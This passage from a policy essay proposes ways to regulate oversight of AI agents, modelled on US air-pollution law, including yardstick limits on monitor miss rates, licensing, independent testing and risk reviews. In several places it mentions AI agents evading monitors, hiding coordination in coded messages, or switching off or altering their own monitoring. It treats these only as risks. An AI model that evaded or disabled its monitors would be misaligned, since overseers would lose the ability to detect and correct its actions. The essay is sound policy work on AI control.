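Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a better method exists. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The Code also preserves workers' rights under the EU's whistleblower directive. ARI would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations, and their reports could trigger an examination of the developer.

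These protections more easily fit an engineer who reports a deception, such as the company switching to its old monitor for the examiner's test. An engineer whose good monitor was never put into use may have no violation to report, because companies are generally free to decide which of their inventions to use. To protect that engineer, a law would have to require developers to report better methods and protect anyone who reveals that a developer failed to do so.

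Financial rewards could also encourage reports, but existing ones may be too small. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US law, the Clean Air Act caps EPA's payments to informants at $10,000 and requires that the tip lead to a conviction or penalty. In the earlier example, the developer gained $200 million by hiding its best result to avoid a two-month delay. An employee with valuable company shares would probably risk far more than $10,000 by reporting it. Whistleblowers also can't reveal methods that the company never developed.

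### Recognition and extra time

Under Recital (f) of the Code, an equally safe but more efficient method merits "consideration for wider adoption". This mainly helps a developer with a cheaper method, who can argue that it should replace a costlier one. A developer with a more effective but expensive method receives no money or extra time, and if the method is more widely adopted, the AI Office could expect the same result from that developer's next model.

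US air law offers a more concrete reward. Under section 112(i)(5), in the U.S. Code (2014), an existing plant that cut its hazardous emissions by at least 90 percent (95 percent for particulates) before EPA first proposed a standard may meet that reduced level instead of the standard for six years past the normal compliance date. The standard applies as soon as the six years end, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

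A percentage cut in the miss rate would be a poor test for AI oversight. A developer that went from 30 percent to 3 would qualify, while one that went from 4 to 2 would not, despite its better result. Developers could also inflate their starting miss rate. Congress anticipated this problem for air pollution and ruled out baselines with artificially high emissions.

The law could instead give a developer that sets a new record extra time to meet it. In the $200 million example, reporting the 2 percent result would delay the leader's next model, which has a miss rate of 3.5 percent. If the leader's new models only had to meet the second-best developer's rate of 4 percent for one year, the leader could report the 2 percent result and still release the new model on time.

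The public would lose little from this exception. Without it, the leader would probably hide its result and release the same model, and nobody else would have to improve. However, other developers may have to meet a stricter limit than the leader whose result prompted it. A leader that expects its models to stay hard to monitor for several years would still have some reason to hide its result.

### Paid and compulsory licences

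A developer with a better method can earn income by licensing it. Licensing also weakens some of the objections to a strict limit, since rivals can buy what they can't build. But the leading developer may refuse to sell, or charge a price that only the largest companies can afford.

Section 308 of the Clean Air Act allows a court to order a patent owner to license its patent on reasonable terms. As the U.S. Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018) sets out, EPA must first apply to the Attorney General, who has to find that a company needs the patent to comply with certain air standards and has no reasonable alternative. The Attorney General must also find that lack of access may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. Section 308 would not have helped the refiners that owed Unocal royalties on cleaner gasoline, because it covers only three sets of federal standards and theirs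 came from California.

EPA's procedure in the eCFR's *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994) also requires the company to make reasonable efforts to buy a licence before applying, and limits each application to one patent. The licence must provide adequate payment to the owner and cover only what the company needs to comply.

Thomas (2013), in *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions*, a report for Congress, found no case in which anyone had used section 308. Some commentators think the threat of a compulsory licence is enough to make owners sell voluntarily. The absence of cases fits that explanation, but it could also mean the provision is too cumbersome to use. Officials have also been reluctant to use similar powers. *Public Patent Powers*, a survey of 68 US laws, notes that the National Institutes of Health has denied every petition to license patents on federally funded inventions to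 other manufacturers.

Section 308 would help even less with AI oversight because it covers only patents. A monitor's value may lie in its training data, code and settings, which a developer can keep as trade secrets. Section 112 also prohibits EPA from requiring measures that compromise trade secrets. A limit on miss rates lets developers choose their method, so a rival would struggle to show that it had no reasonable alternative to a particular patent.

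A new law could extend compulsory licences to software and training data, but a rival might also need months of help from the leader's engineers. Thomas reports that critics expect compulsory licences to reduce research. Puller's model supports this concern where rivals pay nothing, since research fell to zero once 80 percent of each company's technology leaked to the other. A fair fee would reduce the effect, though officials would have to estimate what the method is worth. Widespread licensing is also a security risk, because an agent that learned to evade the monitor at one company could evade it at every company that uses it. The law should probably encourage voluntary licences first, and require them only if rivals have no other realistic way to comply.

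### Setting each limit from the others' results

Yardstick competition more directly addresses the reason for hiding. Andrei Shleifer analysed it in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) for regulated monopolies such as local utilities. If a regulator sets a company's price from the company's own costs, cutting those costs lowers the price and brings the company little benefit. Under Shleifer's scheme, the regulator instead bases each company's price on the average cost of similar companies elsewhere, so a company that cuts its own costs keeps the savings.

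For AI oversight, the regulator would compute each developer's limit from the other developers' miss rates:

*L*ᵢ = (*S* − *m*ᵢ)/(*n* − 1)

Here *m*ᵢ is the developer's own miss rate, *S* is the sum of all the miss rates, and *n* is the number of developers. Subtracting *m*ᵢ excludes the developer's own result. The six miss rates in the earlier example add up to 60, so the leader's limit is (60 − 2)/5 = 11.6 percent and the last developer's is (60 − 30)/5 = 6 percent. The table also gives two stricter versions of the rule.

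| Own miss rate | Limit: average of the other five | Limit: average of the best three others | Limit: best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 6% | 4% |
| 4% | 11.2% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 9% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.7% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% | 3.7% | 2% |

Under all three versions, the leader's limit is the same whether it reports 2 percent or 9 percent. A good result tightens only its rivals' limits, which the leader may welcome. The version in the last column solves the $200 million problem without a fixed period of extra time. The leader's next model has to meet 4 percent, so it can be released at 3.5 percent. This protection lasts until a rival matches the leader's 2 percent, and by then the leader would no longer gain by hiding its result.

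The ratchet effect remains, however. When the leader improves, its rivals must improve too, and their better results then tighten the leader's limit. Suppose each developer's limit is the average of the other five developers' results, and rivals always do just enough to comply. If the leader permanently improves by one percentage point, its limit tightens by 0.2 points after the first round of compliance and by about half a point after the third. The delay still makes disclosure more attractive, especially if a new monitor pays for itself within a year or two.

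The rule also gives developers a reason to exaggerate. A developer that looks better than it is puts its rivals at a disadvantage without immediately hurting itself. The regulator therefore can't rely on results that developers measure themselves.

**The leader could slacken.** With a limit of 11.6 percent, the leader could let its miss rate rise almost sixfold from 2 percent and still comply, which would loosen everyone else's limit by 1.9 points. In Shleifer's model, a company that beats the average earns more. A legal limit only separates companies that comply from those that don't, so it doesn't reward the leader for staying at 2 percent instead of rising to 11.6.

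Using only the best three other developers reduces the problem, because the developer at 30 percent no longer loosens the leader's limit. The regulator could also charge each developer a fee for every percentage point by which its miss rate exceeded the average of the others, and pay it the same amount for every point below that average. At $1 million a point, the leader would receive $9.6 million and the last developer would pay $24 million. The payments always add up to zero, so the scheme needs public money only for administration.

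If a year of oversight costs $60 million divided by the miss rate in percent, as assumed earlier, the fee would have to be much higher to keep the leader at 2 percent. At $1 million a point, the leader would do best by letting its miss rate rise to about 7.7 percent. At $15 million a point, 2 percent would be its cheapest choice. If every developer had the same costs, all of them would choose 2 percent and nobody would pay anything. In reality their costs differ, and such large payments would make gaming the test more tempting.

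**A few developers can also collude.** If all six agree to miss 12 percent of violations, each one's limit is 12 percent and they all comply. If one broke the agreement and reported 4 percent, its limit would stay at 12, but the limit for the other five would fall to 10.4 and they would no longer comply. That makes the agreement somewhat fragile, but the other five could retaliate the following year. Competing car makers have twice been accused of colluding to hold back pollution controls. With so few developers, the regulator needs some evidence that doesn't come from them.

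### Learning what is possible without the developers

Independent tests would provide part of that evidence. An examiner can plant violations without warning and check that the monitor has the same settings as in normal use. This would catch a developer that switches to a weaker monitor for the test, or to an unusually strong one to hurt its rivals.

Several current proposals and rules would support such testing. ARI wants government examiners to test models and inspect safety practices from the start, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers might later take over some of the work, but the government would always do some of the examinations itself, partly so that it can reproduce the verifiers' results.

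The Code requires providers to give independent evaluators adequate free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safety mitigations, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules cover access to models, but an evaluator measuring oversight also needs access to the developer's monitor and the actions it reads.

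Even a perfect examination measures only the oversight a developer has in place. To learn whether better oversight is possible, the government could fund its own research and build a reference monitor from published methods. It would run this monitor on recorded actions from each developer's agents, with the usual planted violations. If a developer's monitor missed 9 percent of the planted violations and the reference monitor missed 5 percent while flagging the same number of actions, the developer could hardly claim that 5 percent was impossible. The regulator would learn this even if the developer had shelved a better method or never looked for one.

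A reference monitor would also weaken collusion, since six developers that agreed on 12 percent would face evidence that 5 percent was feasible. But public researchers may lag behind the best private teams, so their result would show only a minimum of what is possible. A statute modelled on section 112 would have to state that this result counts, because no regulated company would have achieved it.

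### Cooperation and antitrust law

Developers could help each other improve by exchanging methods and reports of failures. The Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, provided they comply with EU law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that direct sharing between companies risks violating antitrust law, and argues that a government agency or private governance body should act as an intermediary.

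An intermediary would suit yardstick competition well because it could collect all the test results and tell each developer only its own limit. From a limit of 11.6 percent, the leader could work out that the other five miss rates add up to 58, but not which company has which rate. If the limit were instead based on the best result among the other developers, the leader could learn from a limit of 4 percent its closest competitor's exact miss rate, though not which company it was.

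A law could protect developers from antitrust claims when they exchange failure reports and test methods through the intermediary. This protection should not cover agreements on how good oversight needs to be, when to introduce a better method, or whether a member may show its results to the regulator. Developers should also file their results separately, so that none of them needs the others' consent to report a better result.

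## When the best available oversight is not good enough

A regulator with honest test results would know which developer's oversight is best, but not whether the best is good enough. A critic of best-available benchmarks could argue as follows:

1. A best-available benchmark compares each developer's oversight with that of other developers.
2. All developers, including the best, may be missing too many serious violations.
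3. A developer can therefore comply with the benchmark while its agents remain dangerous.

The first premise holds for any floor computed from measured results. If every developer's miss rate doubled, the floor would double too, and the same developers would still comply. A regulator can set a standard stricter than the floor, but the EPA rarely does.

The second premise depends on how much harm a missed violation does. In the earlier example, each developer's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are serious violations, or 3,650 a year. Six developers at the 6 percent floor would together miss 1,314 violations a year. If one missed violation in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 12 percent a year. It would still be about 4 percent if all six matched the leader's 2 percent miss rate. But if only one missed violation in ten million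 led to a catastrophe, the chance would be about 0.01 percent a year even at the floor. The floor is the same in both cases because it depends only on miss rates.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The best grade for existential safety in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a D+, which gives the premise some support, but the grades are expert judgments rather than measurements of harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the benchmark can still be useful. A developer that cuts its miss rate from 30 to 6 percent lets through 80 percent fewer violations. The benchmark would do harm mainly if regulators, customers or courts treated compliance as proof of safety.

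### Industry practice as a defence

American courts have long had to decide whether a company is careful enough if it does what its competitors do. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. An evening radio report had forecast strong winds in time for the tugs to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did, but the tugs' only radios were privately owned sets that didn't work.

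The tugs' owner had done what most of the industry did, since only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios. The Second Circuit still held the owner liable. A good radio was cheap, fairly reliable, and gave great protection. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

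That passage supports the critic, because it means even the best company in an industry may be negligent. But the court didn't have to go that far, because some tugs had radios and it could just say that their owners were right and the others "too slack". This narrower reasoning is close to a best-available benchmark, since it holds the less careful companies to what one careful competitor already does.

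The case matters to AI developers because, as the legal publication Lawfare explains, they already owe a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Suppose a developer's agent deletes a hospital's records, and the developer argues that its monitor was as good as anyone's. A court would consider this evidence of care but could still find the developer negligent. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in Open Casebook, treats compliance with custom this way. New Mexico's jury instruction, available on NMOneSource, extends the principle to government rules, so meeting a statutory minimum might help a developer in court without settling the case.

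Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive. They expect AI customs to carry even less weight than most. Custom is useful evidence when it reflects what an industry has learned over many years, and AI developers have had little time to learn. A few companies may also set the practice for the whole industry.

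Courts have traditionally made an exception for doctors, letting the medical profession's customs define proper care. AI developers would struggle to claim the same treatment. Hurwitz and Lu point out that this exception mostly benefits self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it, while computer scientists don't need one. Even the medical exception is weakening. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a 2024 restatement of malpractice law adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which customary practice informs but does not determine.

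A legislature can change this. Some state laws presume that a product is not defective if it meets certain standards, and Congress can displace state negligence claims altogether if it says so clearly. A federal benchmark with such a clause would become the most a developer had to do instead of the minimum, because a developer that met it would face no further liability. Congress could avoid this by stating that compliance is not a defence.

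Negligence law is still a limited remedy for poor oversight across a whole industry. The tug owner could have bought a radio, but if no developer has a monitor that would have stopped the accident, the victim would probably have to argue that the developer should not have run the agent at all, which is a much harder case to win. Compensation also comes after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth.

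Liability may even discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Ramakrishnan warns of this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, while defending negligence as the main basis for suits over frontier AI. A developer that tests its monitor and finds a 40 percent miss rate, for example, has created evidence for a future plaintiff. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

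### What air law does when nobody performs well

When EPA regulated cement kilns, it faced an industry without any good performers. It found no kilns that used control technology for hydrogen chloride, mercury or total hydrocarbons (a surrogate for most of the organic pollutants). It therefore set a floor of "no control" for all three, which meant no limit. EPA argued that without control technology, a kiln's emissions could vary from day to day, so it had no basis for a numeric limit.

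In *National Lime* (2000), the D.C. Circuit held that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set a standard for every listed pollutant, and that the absence of control devices did not excuse the agency from setting one.

The ruling guarantees that a standard will exist, but not that it will be strict. Suppose no developer has a good way to detect when its agents coordinate through coded messages, and the best five miss 80, 84, 86, 87 and 88 percent of planted cases. The regulator would set no limit under EPA's old approach, but *National Lime* would require one, with the floor at the five developers' average miss rate of 85 percent. Such a limit would protect almost nobody, though publishing it would make the weakness hard to ignore.

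A regulator can go beyond the floor, but *National Lime* also shows how easily it can avoid doing so. EPA declined to set a stricter limit on toxic metals, saying it had no data showing that kilns could cut them by switching fuels. But a study in its own files showed that natural gas would reduce them. EPA then said there was too little gas, citing a handwritten note that its lawyer could not read in court. The D.C. Circuit told EPA to reconsider, partly for this reason and partly because EPA had ignored health and environmental effects unrelated to air quality.

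Congress addressed weak floors mainly through section 112(f) of the Act, which requires EPA to return to each industry within eight years and assess the remaining risk. EPA must tighten the standards if necessary to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For pollutants that may cause cancer, it must act if the most exposed person's added lifetime cancer risk is one in a million or higher.

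A case about 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals concerned the meaning of "act". EPA had set technology-based standards for the plants in 1994 and finished its risk review in 2006. It found that the added cancer risk reached 100 in a million at two plants. EPA considered a somewhat stricter rule, then readopted the old one. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA had to bring the risk down to one in a million.

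Silberman (2008) ruled for EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The statute requires EPA to "promulgate standards" when the risk exceeds one in a million but does not specify how strict they must be. Congress had considered a fixed limit for carcinogens but instead endorsed the approach EPA took to benzene in 1989. Under that approach, nobody should face an added risk above 100 in a million, and as many people as possible should face no more than one in a million. EPA could also consider cost when it decided how large a margin of safety was ample.

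EPA may choose a standard anywhere between an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million and one of 100 in a million if it gives adequate reasons. If a million people all faced the added risk, the strictest standard would mean about one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes, and the laxest about a hundred. Silberman called EPA's reading reasonable but not inevitable, and the D.C. Circuit no longer defers to agencies as it did then, so a court reading section 112(f) for the first time today might be stricter.

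An AI law that borrowed the phrase "ample margin of safety" would give its regulator similar freedom to review the remaining risk and change nothing. A legislature that wants the review to matter should set an outer limit itself. It should also require the review before a developer gives agents dangerous permissions, because a review twelve years later would cover models nobody uses any more.

### A risk test that each provider writes for itself

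Commitment 4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows a provider to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the provider determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise the provider must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and assess the risks again. All providers could fail this test at once, whereas they could not all fall below a floor based on their average.

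But each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It normally defines a series of risk tiers based on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to ensure that the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests have underestimated the model or someone gets around its safeguards.

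Two providers with different limits on acceptable risk could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Suppose both estimate a one-in-1,000 yearly chance that their agents will cause a disaster. If one provider accepts no more than one in 10,000 and the other accepts one in 100, the first has to stop and the second can release its model. The more cautious provider loses customers to the other, so competition favours lax limits.

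The provider may not even need a number, because the Code allows qualitative estimates, such as a risk score of "moderate". A provider could honestly call a risk moderate and declare moderate risks acceptable, which would leave outsiders with little to check.

The AI Office provides some control, because it sees the criteria in full and the provider must give it a detailed justification for proceeding, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a provider justifies a release by assuming that its agents have no access to its servers, and later grants that access, the AI Office can show that the provider's own justification no longer holds. The Code also requires the tiers and the safety margin to be appropriate. But to reject a provider's criteria as too lax, the AI Office needs its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and the Code contains no figure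 comparable to EPA's 100 in a million.

If a regulator held every provider to the strictest criteria that any of them uses, the original problem would return, because the strictest criteria in a careless industry may still be too lax.

### Why risk limits may fail again

Defenders of best-available benchmarks can reply that US air law before 1990 required EPA to base limits on risk, and that scientific uncertainty helped keep the agency from listing more than eight pollutants in twenty years. A mediocre minimum standard that applies next year may well save more lives than an ideal limit that is never written.

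To estimate a cancer risk, EPA can combine data on how much of a chemical a plant releases, how much of it reaches the neighbours, and how often people exposed to it fall ill. The uncertainty is greater in AI because nobody has comparable data on how often a missed violation leads to a catastrophe. In the calculation above, changing the assumed rate from one in 10,000 to one in ten million lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe from 12 percent to about 0.01 percent. A regulator would probably halt the industry at the first figure and might do nothing at the second. Developers and their critics would each hire experts to defend the estimate they preferred.

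This is a good reason not to make everything wait for a risk estimate, but a weaker reason to leave risk out. Congress kept risk as a second stage even after twenty years of disappointment. Some judgments about risk also don't need a precise probability. For example, an agent that can switch off its own monitor is more dangerous than one that drafts emails.

When the figures are so uncertain, a great deal depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that must prove an agent is too dangerous will usually fail, but requiring developers to prove that their agents are safe enough may delay many useful ones. One compromise would put the burden on developers where an agent could cause severe and irreversible harm, and on the regulator everywhere else.

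### Adding a risk test and a power to halt

A law could combine the two approaches. Every developer would have to meet the floor. Developers of agents with dangerous permissions would also have to show that the remaining risk was below a legal limit, and the regulator could halt agents that failed. The table applies this rule to three kinds of agent, with a floor of 6 percent.

| Agent | Miss rate | Meets the floor? | Worst plausible harm | Result |
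|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts emails | 15% | No | Embarrassment, leaked information | A few months to improve |
| Writes code in an isolated test system | 5% | Yes | Lost work | May continue |
| Can change the developer's own monitoring system | 2% | Yes, best in the industry | Loss of control over other agents | Halted or restricted unless the developer proves the risk is low enough |

A floor alone would stop the first agent and allow the third. A risk test alone might allow the first, even though its developer could fix the agent's oversight just by copying competitors.

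The limit for the most dangerous agents could be a number of missed violations instead of a probability of disaster. Suppose the law allows each developer 20 missed violations a year. A developer whose agents take a million actions a day, and whose monitor misses 2 percent of violations, would miss 73 a year and exceed the limit. It could cut its miss rate to about 0.5 percent, or limit its agents to about 270,000 actions a day until its monitor improves. Because a better monitor would let it run more agents, the developer would have a reason to build one and show the results. Under a floor alone, the leader gains nothing directly from doing better than the law requires.

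The figure of 20 would still be a political choice, since it depends on how much harm people will accept in exchange for useful agents. The regulator would also have to estimate how many violations occur, and that estimate could be too low if a developer's detection is poor. Having people review a random sample of unflagged actions would help, as would a stricter limit for developers that cannot produce good evidence.

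The power to halt may be weaker than it looks. A regulator that can only shut down a company's entire business will hesitate, especially if customers depend on the company's services or if all the developers fail at the same time. It is more likely to use narrower powers, such as withdrawing an agent's access to servers or capping the number of actions it takes. A short emergency halt, followed by prompt court review, would limit the harm from mistakes.

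The law should also prevent the risk test from weakening the floor. EPA cited low cancer risk when it repealed its stricter limit for power plants in 2026. If a finding of low risk could never excuse an AI developer from meeting the floor, a mistaken estimate would do less damage.

The combined rule costs more to run than a floor and requires more judgment, but it is probably still the better choice for agents that could cause irreversible harm. The floor may be enough for an agent that drafts emails.

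### One flaw in every monitor

A common benchmark could lead every developer to adopt the leader's method, including its flaws. Suppose six developers each have a monitor that misses 6 percent of violations. If the monitors fail independently, the chance that a particular trick gets past all six is 0.06⁶, or about one in 21 million. If all six use the same monitor, that chance is 6 percent. The average number of missed violations is the same in both cases, but with a shared monitor, a trick that gets past one developer gets past all of them, so no competitor can notice it and warn the others.

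Monitors are never fully independent of each other, because developers train them on similar data and hire from the same pool of researchers. The benchmark could make them even less independent. Hurwitz and Lu note that standards in general can hamper competing technologies that don't conform to them.

A defender can answer that a limit on results lets developers choose their methods. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* similarly lets providers depart from its listed cybersecurity measures if their alternatives achieve the same objectives. This reply works better against work practice standards, which prescribe the method itself, than against a rule based on a common test, because different monitors tuned to the same test may all miss whatever the test leaves out.

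The regulator could reduce this risk by using several examiners who design their tests independently, and by separately scoring kinds of violation that no developer has seen before. It could also run each developer's monitor on the violations that other monitors missed. If all six monitors miss the same violations, the industry has a shared flaw that the individual miss rates would not reveal.

Some uniformity in monitoring is worth accepting. If a developer's own monitor misses 30 percent of violations, the public gains little from its being different. The developer could run the leader's monitor alongside its own and have staff review what either one flags. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, but an agent would have to evade two different monitors.

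### Oversight that only large developers can afford

Meeting a benchmark based on the best performers may also cost more than small developers can afford. If a good monitor costs $20 million to build, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 40 percent for one with $50 million. Large developers may welcome such a rule because it burdens smaller competitors more, as companies in other industries have done.

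The Code allows smaller companies to comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate. Small and mid-sized providers may put less detail in their reports on each model, and they can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring after release. But Commitment 4 makes no exception for them, so a small provider must still hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

It seems safer to base oversight requirements on what an agent can do than on the size of its developer. An agent with access to a hospital's servers can do the same damage whether its developer has fifty employees or five thousand. A lower standard for small companies would also encourage large ones to move risky work into small subsidiaries or partner firms. With requirements based on what agents can do, a small company would have light duties unless its agents were dangerous.

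The cost of monitoring may also be a smaller problem than it looks, because a company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay for a monitor too. The companies most at risk are those that build agents on someone else's model. The law could let them rely on the model provider's monitoring if it covers the tools they add. A government could also build a reference monitor from published methods and offer it to small developers at cost. But if many developers used it, they would share its blind spots, so the regulator would need to test it more thoroughly than any single company's monitor.
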